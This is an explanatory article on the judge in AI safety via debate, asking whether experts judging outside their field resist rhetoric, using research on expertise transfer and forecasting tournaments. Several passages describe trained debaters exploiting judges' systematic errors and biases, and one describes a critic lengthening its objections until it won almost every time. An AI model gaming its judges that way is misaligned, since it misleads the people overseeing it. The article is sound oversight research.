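# Expert judges outside their field: how far expertise protects against rhetoric in AI debates

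## The judge in an AI debate and what it means to be an expert

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot reliably answer on their own. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems more capable than their supervisors.

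Debate addresses a gap in ordinary training on human feedback. A person who compares two answers rewards the one that looks better, so if that person cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible one, the system learns to give plausible answers. Debate adds an opponent that is rewarded for exposing flaws the judge would have missed. The judge still decides who wins, so the choice of judge is important. Experts seem the natural choice, though their expertise is limited to a field and many of the questions worth debating draw on more than one.

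### How a debate runs

In the simplest version, both systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues let the systems choose their answers, which may be the same. In experiments, researchers commonly assign one side a true answer and the other a false one, so they can count how often the side with the true answer wins.

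Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the choice of a holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The Alaska side objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the Bali side replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the Alaska side has no answer, Bali wins. The full case for Bali is a large tree of points and counterpoints about beaches, prices, flights and so on, and the debate follows only one path through it. If both sides are strong and each picks its best move, that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as a single game between two Go masters is evidence about the opening move.

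The verdict then becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-reward outputs more likely. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model this way on mathematics problems, in a variant of debate where one player writes a solution and the other criticises it. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. The writer's reward was the fraction *r* of votes for the solution, and the critic's was 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight gave the writer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model played both roles and learned from both.

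Human verdicts are slower and more expensive than a model's, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model, a reward predictor, on a sample of human judgments and letting it decide most of the debates. If the human judges habitually made a mistake, the predictor would learn to reproduce it, and the debaters would learn to win by exploiting it. The finished system can later answer questions without any debate, so there may be nobody arguing the other side.

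Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge hears no opponent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares how well the two protocols help a weak judge assign reward labels to a stronger model's answers for training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that human judges who were not experts in the subjects under debate became more accurate after a debate but not after a consultancy.

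### What the method asks of the judge

The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A debater defending a false answer has to support it with arguments, and the opponent needs to find only one flaw in them. The judge only has to recognise the flaw once the opponent points it out, and need not be able to find it unaided.

Counting prime numbers shows the mechanism clearly. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below some number, and there are too many for the judge to count. One debater states a total, along with totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the overall total is false and the halves add up to it, at least one of the halves must be false too. The opponent picks a false half. The debater then splits that half in two and gives a total for each part, the opponent again picks a false one, and the range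 shrinks until they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues generalise the point with an analogy from complexity theory. Let *H* be the judge's procedure, which reads a question *q* and a series of statements and returns true or false. A debater can force a win if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = true,

that is, if there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement, and so on, after which the judge accepts. A judge who works alone in polynomial time (roughly, with a workload that grows manageably as the question gets longer) can settle only the class of problems known as P. With the same limit on the judge, perfect play in a debate of polynomial length can settle anything in PSPACE, the much larger class (as far as anyone believes) of problems solvable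 with a polynomial amount of memory. The theorem, however, lets the designer choose *H* to suit the problem. A human judge comes with whatever *H* he or she happens to have.

Geoffrey Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell took up that difficulty a year later in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which describes debate as an amplifier. Debate could lead a biased judge to better answers than he or she would reach alone, provided the judge gives up the bias when someone exposes it. If the judge instead welcomes whatever supports the bias, the answers could get worse, because the debaters' best strategy is then to reinforce the bias. Irving and Askell suggest that debate may work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail below it, but they call this only an intuition and note that the threshold might differ widely from question to question.

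Later theoretical work still treats the judge's reliability as an open assumption. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that a system trained by debate is safe. One requirement is that human input reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that humans actually judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that even if people err on no more than a small fraction ε of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters may steer towards an unusual set of questions, most of which fall within that fraction. A low average error rate therefore gives little assurance if the errors cluster where a debater can reach them, and for a specialist, an obvious place for them to cluster is outside the specialty.

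Rhetoric is the most likely means of exploiting such errors. Here it means any feature of an argument that persuades without bearing on whether the conclusion is true. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested four examples: technical jargon that adds no substance, sheer length, an early framing that anchors later judgment, and logical fallacies such as the false dilemma. The researchers inserted these into AI-written debates about detective stories, sometimes on the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes on the side accusing an innocent suspect. Among 369 human judges, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the added rhetoric (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The effects of the individual devices were too uncertain to establish. The researchers had also kept only debates in which the device had already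 swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure applies to rhetoric selected for being persuasive. That may be the relevant kind, since training also selects for arguments that persuade the judge. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's objections kept getting longer until it won on almost every problem, and the researchers had to impose a word limit.

### Fields, experts and laypeople

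The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's definition of expertise suits this problem because it ties expertise to particular questions. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), he defines a field as a set of questions, which may be much narrower than an academic discipline and may have blurred edges. An expert in a field at a given time must have enough relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough relevant skill to evaluate that evidence well. A good statistician who has read none of a drug's trials lacks the evidence to be an expert on it, and someone who has read them all without understanding statistics lacks the skill.

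Ballantyne's definition allows experts to disagree with each other, to leave questions open and to be wrong. Newton counts as an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken, because he had the evidence then available and weighed it well. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, ties expertise more closely to truth. On his account, an expert holds more true beliefs or fewer false ones about a domain than the vast majority of people, has a substantial stock of truths in absolute terms, and can use that stock to answer new questions. A careful thinker misled by the available evidence can therefore be an expert on Ballantyne's account but not on Goldman's. This means that Ballantyne's kind of expertise does not guarantee the correct verdicts a debate needs, even when judges stay within their own field.

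Expertise in either sense differs from credentials. A degree, a post or a reputation gives a person the standing to speak on a subject, and Ballantyne observes that people normally mean this standing when they call someone an "expert" on a vast discipline. Goldman likewise separates being an expert from being widely believed to be one. The distinction matters when recruiting judges, because credentials are what a recruiter can see. A professor of medicine, for example, has a credential that covers all of medicine but the evidence and skill for only part of it.

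General intelligence is different from expertise in a field. In *A Day at the Races*, Ceci and Liker studied regular racegoers and found that they picked winners using extremely complex reasoning, with many variables at once, although some of them had low IQ scores. Their skill was specific to racing. If people with low test scores can reason this way in a familiar setting, then general intelligence is a poor proxy for knowing a field, and a judge's brilliance elsewhere does not by itself establish competence on the question being debated.

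A person's home field is the set of questions for which they have both the evidence and the skill. An out-of-field expert has a home field but is judging a question outside it. A layperson, as a judge, has no home field relevant to the question. Goldman's "novice" is similar to a layperson, and has either no opinions in the domain or too little confidence in them to use them in choosing between rival experts. These are matters of degree, and some novices know nearly as much as some experts. But when Goldman describes the philosopher John Hardwig's view that laypeople can only trust experts blindly, he puts "a scientist in a different field" in the same position as the layperson.

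### A question that needs two fields

Irving and Askell list lack of domain knowledge as one reason people give wrong answers when asked what an AI system should do. Their example is deciding whether an injury constitutes medical malpractice, which may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. They add that some questions may require so many specialties that no single person has them all.

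The legal test for negligence involves both law and medicine. *It's not my fault although it might be*, an article on chiropractic practice, sets out the four things a claim needs: a harm that the law recognises, a duty of care towards the person harmed, a breach of that duty, and a causal link from the breach to the harm. Claimants usually show the link with some version of the "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the negligent conduct. Applying the test takes medical knowledge, since someone has to say what would have happened to the patient under proper care. Whether there was a breach depends on the standard of care, which is roughly what fellow professionals would do in a similar situation. That standard is only partly a medical matter. Its definition varies between US states, according to *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit*, and it can include a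 reasonable precaution that the profession has not generally adopted. *Can Research Articles Published in Medical Journals be Used as Expert Evidence* notes that in India, a doctor who departs from clinical guidelines may owe an explanation but has not automatically breached the legal standard.

The outcome of an American case, *Helling v. Carey*, depended on this gap. A patient lost her eyesight to glaucoma and sued her ophthalmologist, who had not tested for it. The defence argued that glaucoma was so rare in patients under 40 that testing them was not standard practice. The ophthalmologist won at trial and on appeal, but the Washington State Supreme Court overturned the verdict.

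Suppose the same dispute is argued as an AI debate with an ophthalmologist as judge. One system argues that the failure to test was malpractice, and the other argues that it was not. The second system points out that the disease is rare at that age and that other ophthalmologists do not test for it. The judge can confirm both statements from experience and may feel that they settle the matter. Whether they do is a question of law, and it is the crux of the debate, the single claim that decides the verdict. If the judge were instead a malpractice lawyer and the debate were about causation, the judge would know the but-for test but could not tell whether an earlier pressure reading would have saved the patient's sight.

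Ballantyne calls this a hybridized question, meaning that answering it takes evidence, skills or both from two or more fields. What caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous is another such question, since palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers each have part of the answer. An expert who confidently answers a hybridized question using only one field's evidence and skills risks what Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing, which is passing judgment in a field where one lacks competence.

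### The argument against relying on a single expert

These pieces combine into an argument that an expert judge may offer less protection than the title suggests. It has four premises.

1. The accuracy of experts does not carry far beyond their home field.
2. Experts often fail to notice when they have left it.
3. Resistance to rhetoric rests on knowledge of the field under discussion.
4. Important debates span several fields.

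Therefore a single expert judging such a debate may be as exposed to rhetoric as a layperson.

The conclusion is about how exposed a judge is to rhetoric on the claims that decide the debate. The ophthalmologist still knows far more than a layperson about eyes, but that knowledge helps less if the deciding claim is a point of law. The debaters have a lot of influence over which claim decides the debate, because a debate follows one line of argument and they choose it.

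Even if experts' accuracy does not carry over to other fields, an ophthalmologist who noticed that the debate had moved into law could decline to give a verdict, lower their confidence or call in a lawyer. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that experts often fail to notice when a question falls outside their field.

Most of the disagreement is likely to be about where resistance to rhetoric comes from. Irving and Askell grant that expertise often fails to generalise across domains, but they hold that the ability to judge a debate differs from knowledge, and that skill in evaluating arguments might transfer where expertise does not. If they are right, an expert from another field could spot a false dilemma in a legal argument without knowing any law, and so would keep an advantage over a layperson. The opposing view is that people can recognise a dilemma as false only if they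 know the option it leaves out. The missing option in the glaucoma case is that a whole profession's ordinary practice can fall below the legal standard, and an ophthalmologist may never have had reason to learn this.

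## How far expert skill carries into another field

The argument's first premise is that experts' accuracy does not extend far beyond their own field. Psychologists study this as transfer, which means using knowledge or skill learned in one setting in another. Transfer is near when the settings are similar, as when a mechanic repairs a new model of car whose engine resembles the old one, and far when they look unrelated, as when a chess player applies a principle of the game to a business decision. An expert who judges a debate outside their field relies on transfer, and how near or far that transfer is depends on both the expert and the debate.

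### What experts have that novices lack

Early research on expertise relied heavily on chess, where playing strength is easy to measure. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot looked for signs that masters consider more moves than weaker players or search further ahead, and found none. Masters were good at coming up with the right moves to consider, while weaker players spent a lot of time analysing bad ones. Masters also stood out on a memory test, rebuilding a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

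Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master put about 16 pieces back correctly at the first attempt, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon placed the pieces at random, the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

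A generally better memory would have helped the master on both kinds of board. Chase and Simon proposed that the master sees "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that a player can store as a single item. Masters, like everyone else, can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but five chunks of four or five pieces each would cover most of a position. Chase and Simon tested only one player at each level. Later experiments generally found that strong players keep some advantage on random boards, though a much smaller one.

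The master's recall also varied among positions from real games, some of which can be unfamiliar even to a master. It was 81% on positions from master games that were not in the middle of an exchange of pieces. It was 62% on an earlier set that included some weaker players' games and some half-finished exchanges, and the master complained that certain positions in that set looked "unreasonable".

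The same pattern appears in other fields. According to the National Academies' *How People Learn* (2000), a review of research on learning, general strategies and general abilities such as memory and intelligence don't fully explain why experts do better than novices. Experts also know a great deal about their subject, which affects what they notice and how they organise and interpret it. An ophthalmologist can draw on this kind of knowledge when hearing a claim about eye pressure. If the debate turns to the legal standard of care, the ophthalmologist is roughly like a chess master looking at a board whose patterns mean nothing to them.

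Unlike chess, many questions worth debating have no fixed rules or clear winner. In *On the Domain Specificity of Expertise in an Ill-Structured Domain*, Zeitz (1990) looked for the same effect in literature, with 16 doctoral students in English, 13 in engineering and 24 high-school students. The English students remembered the gist of a poem better than the engineers did, and the engineers remembered the gist of a scientific text better. Everyone also listed topics for an essay on each text. The English students offered far more interpretations of the poem and of a short story than the other groups, but their lead shrank on the scientific text. That text still left room for interpretation, since 22 of the 28 interpretations they offered were different from one another.

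The English students seem to have been skilled mainly at reading literature, and much less at reading other kinds of writing. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a trained reader will see through the rhetoric in a debate transcript on any subject.

### Why transfer has no single size

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether far transfer happens at all. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argue in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) that the dispute has made little progress because researchers compare unlike cases. Two tasks can be "far" apart in several ways, and Barnett and Ceci sort the literature along nine dimensions.

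Three of the dimensions describe what a person carries over:

- the kind of skill, which may be a fixed procedure or a general principle
- the kind of improvement that researchers look for, such as greater speed, greater accuracy or a better approach
- the demand on memory, which is low if someone tells the person which method to use and high if the person has to recall it and see that it applies

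The other six describe where and when the person uses it: the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the time since learning, the purpose of the task, the social setting and the medium, such as speech or writing.

Two experts can therefore be at different distances from the same debate. A malpractice lawyer judging a dispute about the causes of glaucoma is in another field of knowledge, but is still reading opposed arguments and deciding between them. For a laboratory chemist judging the same dispute, the purpose and social setting are also new, because chemists do not usually listen to advocates at work. Barnett and Ceci conclude that estimating one effect size for far transfer is misguided. They find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but the conditions that matter for many key questions remain untested. The premise about experts' accuracy is likewise too general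 to be simply true or false, and has to be checked for particular skills at particular distances.

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak's experiments of the early 1980s show how much the demand on memory matters. They used a problem in which a doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about one student in ten finds this solution unaided.

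Some students first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode if a large force passes over them, so the general divides the army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive at the same time. The story contains the solution to the medical problem, but only about three in ten students solved the problem unprompted, even though they had read the story just minutes before. When the experimenters mentioned that the story might help, about three quarters solved it.

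Most of these students could use the idea but did not notice that it applied. This failure is less worrying in a debate than for someone working alone, because the opposing debater has an incentive to supply the hint. If a legal argument has the same flaw as a medical argument that the ophthalmologist would reject at once, the opponent can point out the resemblance. But a debater can also offer a false analogy. The judge then has to decide whether the two cases match in the respects that matter, which is hard without knowing something about both.

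### Experts working on another field's problems

A few researchers have tested transfer directly by giving experts a problem from outside their specialty. In 1983, James Voss and two colleagues asked people how they would increase crop production if they were in charge of the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of low productivity. *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) describes the four groups who took part: political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialised in other subjects such as Latin America, chemists from a university faculty, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

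Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was, then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists and undergraduates spent little time on this and proposed many solutions that were more concrete. Only the Soviet specialists supported their solutions with long chains of argument. The other political scientists approached the problem as the specialists did, but their supporting arguments were as short as those of the chemists and undergraduates.

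The chemists are the clearest evidence for the premise, because they performed no differently from undergraduates despite years of scientific work. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, since the undergraduates were studying the country in question. Schunn and Anderson add that the chemists may have had the right skills but lacked the knowledge to use them on this task. For a judge working alone, it makes no practical difference whether the skills or the knowledge are missing. In a debate it could matter, because the debaters supply facts that the judge lacks, although each debater picks facts that help its own side.

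Expert skill carried over better in a study where the problem was closer to the experts' own field. In *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*, Schraagen asked people to plan a study of what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola compared with Pepsi and another brand. The participants were psychologists who studied the senses, psychologists who worked on other subjects, graduate students and undergraduates. The psychologists from other areas had no special knowledge of taste, but they broke the problem into parts and worked through them in a sensible order, much as the specialists did. Specialists in the senses then rated the designs and gave their fellow specialists much higher ratings. Schunn and Anderson report that the designs by psychologists from other areas were perfectly logical but unlikely to work, for practical reasons.

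This result matters for debate because a judge who knows how a good study should look, but not what goes wrong in practice, could accept a proposal that is sound on paper but useless. The opposing debater can name the practical obstacle, but the judge still has to decide whether it is serious.

Schunn and Anderson's own experiment covered more skills. They recruited four psychologists who studied memory, six social and developmental psychologists, and 30 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. The two groups of psychologists had similar careers, except that the memory researchers averaged 20 publications on memory and the others averaged 1.5. Everyone worked on the spacing effect, the finding that people remember material better if they spread out their study sessions.

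The participants read about two explanations. One was that people associate a memory with the context in which they learned it, such as the room or their mood. Spread-out sessions take place in more varied contexts, so one of them is more likely to resemble the context of the test. The other was that the mind adjusts how fast it forgets material to how often the material has come up, and keeps it longer if it tends to return after long gaps. The participants had 40 minutes to design experiments on a computer, which returned simulated results, and to decide whether either explanation was right.

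On general skills, the social and developmental psychologists were as good as the memory researchers. All ten psychologists mentioned the theories while designing their first experiment. Among the undergraduates, 64% of those with higher mathematics scores and 6% of those with lower scores mentioned the theories while designing any of their experiments. More than a third of the undergraduates based a conclusion about at least one theory purely on their own opinions or experience, which no psychologist did. Undergraduates also reported patterns that were only noise in the data, a mistake the psychologists almost never made. Since the two groups of undergraduates performed almost equally well overall, Schunn and Anderson doubt that general reasoning ability explains the psychologists' lead.

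The social and developmental psychologists did no better than the undergraduates on skills specific to memory research. They often failed to match the gap between study sessions to the delay before the test, a comparison that matters under one of the theories. They were also less likely than the memory researchers to vary the type of memory test, because they could not learn from the instructions that results often depend on it.

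The simulated results contradicted the theory about context, and all four memory researchers also rejected it, but far fewer people in the other groups did. The psychologists as a whole were more likely than the undergraduates to notice results that did not fit the other theory, which the data generally favoured. But good method did not reliably lead the outsiders to the specialists' conclusion, which matters for debate because a judge has to reach a conclusion.

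The study included only ten psychologists, so the individual comparisons are weak, and Schunn and Anderson labeled differences as suggestive at a much looser statistical threshold than usual. They also chose a problem that, unlike many technical debates, was free of jargon and easy to explain to a novice. Social and memory psychologists go to different conferences and publish in different journals, but they share a good deal of training in how to run experiments, far more than a doctor and a lawyer share.

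### Historians outside their period

Historians provide the best evidence that a skill useful to a debate judge can transfer, because much of their training is in weighing sources that disagree. The educational psychologist Sam Wineburg gave eight historians and eight very able high-school students contradictory documents about the fighting at Lexington Green in 1775, which opened the American Revolutionary War. The documents included eyewitness accounts, a textbook passage and an extract from a novel. Wineburg described the results in an article for the American Historical Association (1992).

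Four of the historians did not work on the United States. Their subjects included Asian history and a medieval Jewish sect. On a quiz about the Revolutionary period they averaged 35%, and two scored below 20%. They still read the documents the same way their colleagues did. The historians usually first checked who had written a document, while the students tended to start at the first word and read to the end.

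At the end, everyone ranked the documents by trustworthiness. The average correlation between two historians' rankings was 0.65, compared with 0.14 among the students. All eight historians gave first or second place to the diary of a British officer who admitted losing control of his troops. They ranked the textbook last, below the novel, while three students ranked the textbook at or near the top.

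People with the same training could share the same mistakes, so the historians' agreement doesn't prove that their ranking was accurate. But they had good reasons for it. An officer who admits something that makes him look bad is probably not inventing it, and a reader can see that without knowing much about 1775.

A later study, *Reading Abraham Lincoln* (Wineburg, 1998), compared two professors of American history in more detail. One had spent his career on Lincoln and the Civil War. The other specialized in something else and had studied the period for his graduate examinations, but not extensively since. Both thought aloud as they read seven documents bearing on Lincoln's views on race.

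The Lincoln scholar identified the main issues within four minutes, while his colleague took 43. The colleague said 21 times that he did not know or understand something, compared with seven for the Lincoln scholar, and referred back to earlier documents 20 times, compared with three. His breakthrough came when he read a writer who claimed that God had made Africans to be slaves. He went back through the earlier documents to see whether Lincoln had ever appealed to God in the same way, and found that Lincoln's case against slavery rested on natural rights and the Declaration of Independence. By the end, his interpretation was similar to the one the Lincoln scholar had started with.

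Wineburg had also given the documents to 14 college students training to be teachers. Some of them took Lincoln's words at face value. Others explained the apparent contradictions by imagining Lincoln as a modern politician, with speech writers and press conferences. The historian outside his specialty instead suspected that the contradictions might come from his own ignorance of the nineteenth century, and kept looking.

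This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person working in a neighbouring period under good conditions. He could take as long as he liked and reread whatever he wanted, and Wineburg had chosen the documents to represent a range of opinion. In a debate, each side chooses its evidence to win, so the passage that would resolve the judge's confusion may be missing unless the opponent thinks to include it.

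### Which skills depend on background knowledge

Schunn and Anderson's way of classifying skills helps to explain these results. They write each skill as a rule with a condition and an action. One rule is that once researchers have the results of an experiment, they should relate them to the theories under test. Anyone can tell when that rule applies, so it works in every experimental field. Another general rule is to avoid experimental conditions so easy or so hard that everyone scores close to 100% or close to zero. All psychologists know why such results are uninformative, but predicting which conditions will produce them takes experience of memory research.

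Many good habits of thought depend on knowing the subject. For example, "investigate anything surprising" is sound advice in any science, but a person with no expectations about a subject cannot be surprised by it. Schunn and Anderson also cite the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld's finding that success with general problem-solving advice in mathematics depended on knowing the relevant area.

On this account, an out-of-field expert should be able to check where a claim comes from, compare one account with another, ask whether evidence was offered or only asserted, and withhold judgment. The expert should also be able to spot contradictions, at least when both halves are stated openly. Socrates exposed inconsistencies in the beliefs of eminent Athenians, and Ballantyne says that recognising an inconsistency may not require any expertise in the other person's field. Experts who pass judgment outside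 their own field may defend doing so by appealing to these skills.

The same expert will have more trouble telling whether a number is implausible, whether a logical plan would work in practice, or whether an argument leaves out a point any specialist would raise. Even checking sources takes some knowledge. One historian in the Lexington study remembered a detail about the battle, turned back to check its source, and laughed when he saw that the author was Howard Fast, because he knew Fast was a novelist.

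A little knowledge can also mislead. The most knowledgeable of the high-school students in the Lexington study knew that the colonies had declared independence in 1776. When he read a 1775 letter in which the colonists professed loyalty to the king, he assumed they were hiding their real aim and did not consider that they might have changed their minds later. An ophthalmologist who knows what other ophthalmologists do would make a similar mistake by assuming that the law requires nothing more.

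An out-of-field expert is therefore likely to fall somewhere between a specialist and a layperson, depending on how much the two fields have in common. Wineburg cites Vimla Patel and Guy Groen's distinction between "specific" expertise, such as a cardiologist's knowledge of the heart, and "generic" expertise, which any doctor has. A patient choosing a heart surgeon wants specific expertise, but a passenger who has a heart attack on an aeroplane would still benefit from an eye doctor's generic expertise.

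When two fields are as far apart as chemistry and Soviet agriculture, the expert's advantage over a student may be very small. This supports Irving and Askell's suggestion that skill in evaluating arguments could transfer where knowledge does not, but only for the parts of evaluation that need no background knowledge. No expert in these experiments judged between two opponents who were both trying to win, so the results don't show how well even those parts hold up against skilled persuasion.

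### Fields that produce little expertise at home

The comparison so far depends on experts being accurate within their own field. Experts in some fields are not, so they have less skill to transfer to another.

James Shanteau reviewed studies of professional judgment in *Competence in Experts* (1992) and found large differences between occupations. Astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and chess masters tended to perform well. Clinical psychologists, parole officers, personnel selectors, stockbrokers and court judges tended to perform badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some tasks and badly at others. Shanteau attributed much of this to the work itself. Experts do better when they judge fairly stable physical things than when they predict human behaviour. They also do better when the same kind of problem recurs and they can find out whether they were right.

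In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition only if the environment is regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the expert has had a long time to learn those cues with prompt, clear feedback. They came to the subject from opposite sides. Kahneman was known for research on errors of judgment, and Klein for studies of firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions very quickly.

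A field can have regular patterns even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker involves a lot of luck, but the odds are stable, so a player can become skilled at it. Picking individual shares is different. Public information predicts very little about how a share will do, so even long practice teaches little.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease, and each success would have made him more confident.

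Feedback can also differ between tasks within one job, so Kahneman and Klein expect professionals to have real skill at some tasks and little at others. For example, a doctor who sees within hours whether a drug has worked may never learn how the patient fared ten years later, and a debate could depend on the answer to either question.

These conditions apply most strictly to quick, intuitive judgments. A debate judge can take time, work through an argument and look at statistics that someone else has compiled, which may make up for poor intuition. But judging debates is also a learned skill, and debate is most needed on questions whose answers nobody can check independently, so judges never find out whether their verdicts on those questions were right. They can practise on questions with known answers, but how much that helps depends on how well the skill transfers to questions without them.

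Philip Tetlock tested experts on predicting political events years ahead. That task meets neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions well, because history seldom repeats itself closely and the outcome comes long after the forecast.

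## What forecasting tournaments show about experts

In a forecasting tournament, many people assign probabilities to the same future events and are scored by the same rule once the outcomes are known. Researchers can then compare experts with non-experts, and experts forecasting in their own field with experts forecasting outside it. The results bear directly on the premise that experts' accuracy does not extend far beyond their own field, although the best-known study supports a rather different claim.

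### How to score a forecast

A pundit who says that a war "might" break out is hard to prove wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. Tournaments therefore ask for numbers, and a common way to score them is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event it is

(*p* − *o*)²,

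where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all events, and lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. On average, forecasters get their best score by stating the probability they really believe.

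The Brier score reflects two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about 10% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give different probabilities to events that will happen and events that won't.

Suppose ten governments face elections and three of them lose. Ana gives every government a 30% chance of losing. Ben gives four of them a 60% chance and the other six a 10% chance, and the three losers are all among his four. Ana's calibration is perfect, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which governments were in danger. Ben's calibration is slightly off, since 75% of his first group lost and none of his second group did, but he has separated the governments well. The two abilities fit together as

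Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + calibration error − discrimination,

where *b* is the share of events that happened, here 0.3. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often such events occurred. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and *b*.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| *b*(1 − *b*) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.015 |
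| Discrimination | 0 | 0.135 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.09 |

A debate judge needs discrimination above all. If the right answer is equally likely to be on either side, a judge who puts the odds at 50–50 in every debate is perfectly calibrated but gives the debaters nothing to learn from.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large study of this kind, published as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007), he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. He asked them about regions and subjects inside and outside their expertise, and by 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts. Tetlock and his co-authors later gave the total as about 29,000 predictions, probably because a typical question asked for three probabilities.

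Collins describes the format in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. One question might ask whether a government would lose power, keep its position or strengthen it at the next election, and another whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Participants rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. Tetlock compared their answers with those of an imaginary chimp that gives every outcome the same chance.

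The experts, who typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field, barely did better than chance. Simply predicting that the recent past would continue worked better, and more sophisticated statistical models did much better. Tschoegl and Armstrong report that the experts were at best slightly more accurate than well-informed non-experts. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, a result that Collins says popular accounts of the book rarely mention.

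Tetlock's comparison of experts' forecasts inside and outside their specialty is his most relevant result for choosing a debate judge. Collins reports that accuracy did not depend on whether experts were forecasting in their own area, or on how long they had worked in it. In a chapter-by-chapter summary of Tetlock's book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte likewise reports that experts did about as well as "dilettantes", who were still sophisticated professionals. People who forecast well in their own area also tended to forecast well outside it.

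Forecasters in general gave too much probability to change and too little to things staying as they were, and LeCompte reports that experts erred further in this direction than dilettantes. Menand writes in *Everybody's an Expert*, a *New Yorker* review, that knowing a little may make a forecaster more reliable, but knowing a lot can make one less so. One possible reason is that a specialist on a country can think of many more ways for its government to fall.

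### Little advantage at home

Tetlock's study suggests that experts have little special forecasting skill to lose when they leave their field, which is different from having skill that fails to transfer. If an expert were right 90% of the time in their field and 60% elsewhere, they would have real skill and lose most of it outside the field, so a debate designer would gain a great deal by matching them to the right questions. If they were right 62% of the time in their field and 60% elsewhere, matching would achieve almost nothing.

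Tetlock's experts resembled the expert who scores 62% in their own field and 60% outside it. Their limited accuracy seems to have carried over almost fully to other subjects. His study therefore gives little support to the premise that accuracy falls outside an expert's field, but it does give good reason to doubt that a specialist in politics will be accurate on any subject.

Professionals forecasting outside their specialty did much better than undergraduates, which complicates the conclusion that an out-of-field expert may be no better than a layperson. But well-informed non-experts did about as well as the experts, so the professionals' lead may have come from following world affairs rather than from their training. The professionals also weren't very far outside their fields. A specialist in one region's politics who answers questions about another region is much closer to their own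 field than the chemists whom Voss asked to run Soviet agriculture.

Even the experts' weak performance in their own fields has several explanations besides a lack of knowledge. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study was not designed to bring out people's best work. Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part, and there was no public contest. Collins suspects that the experts gave many of their answers without much thought. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that rescored some of the old questions on national borders and nuclear weapons, adds that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

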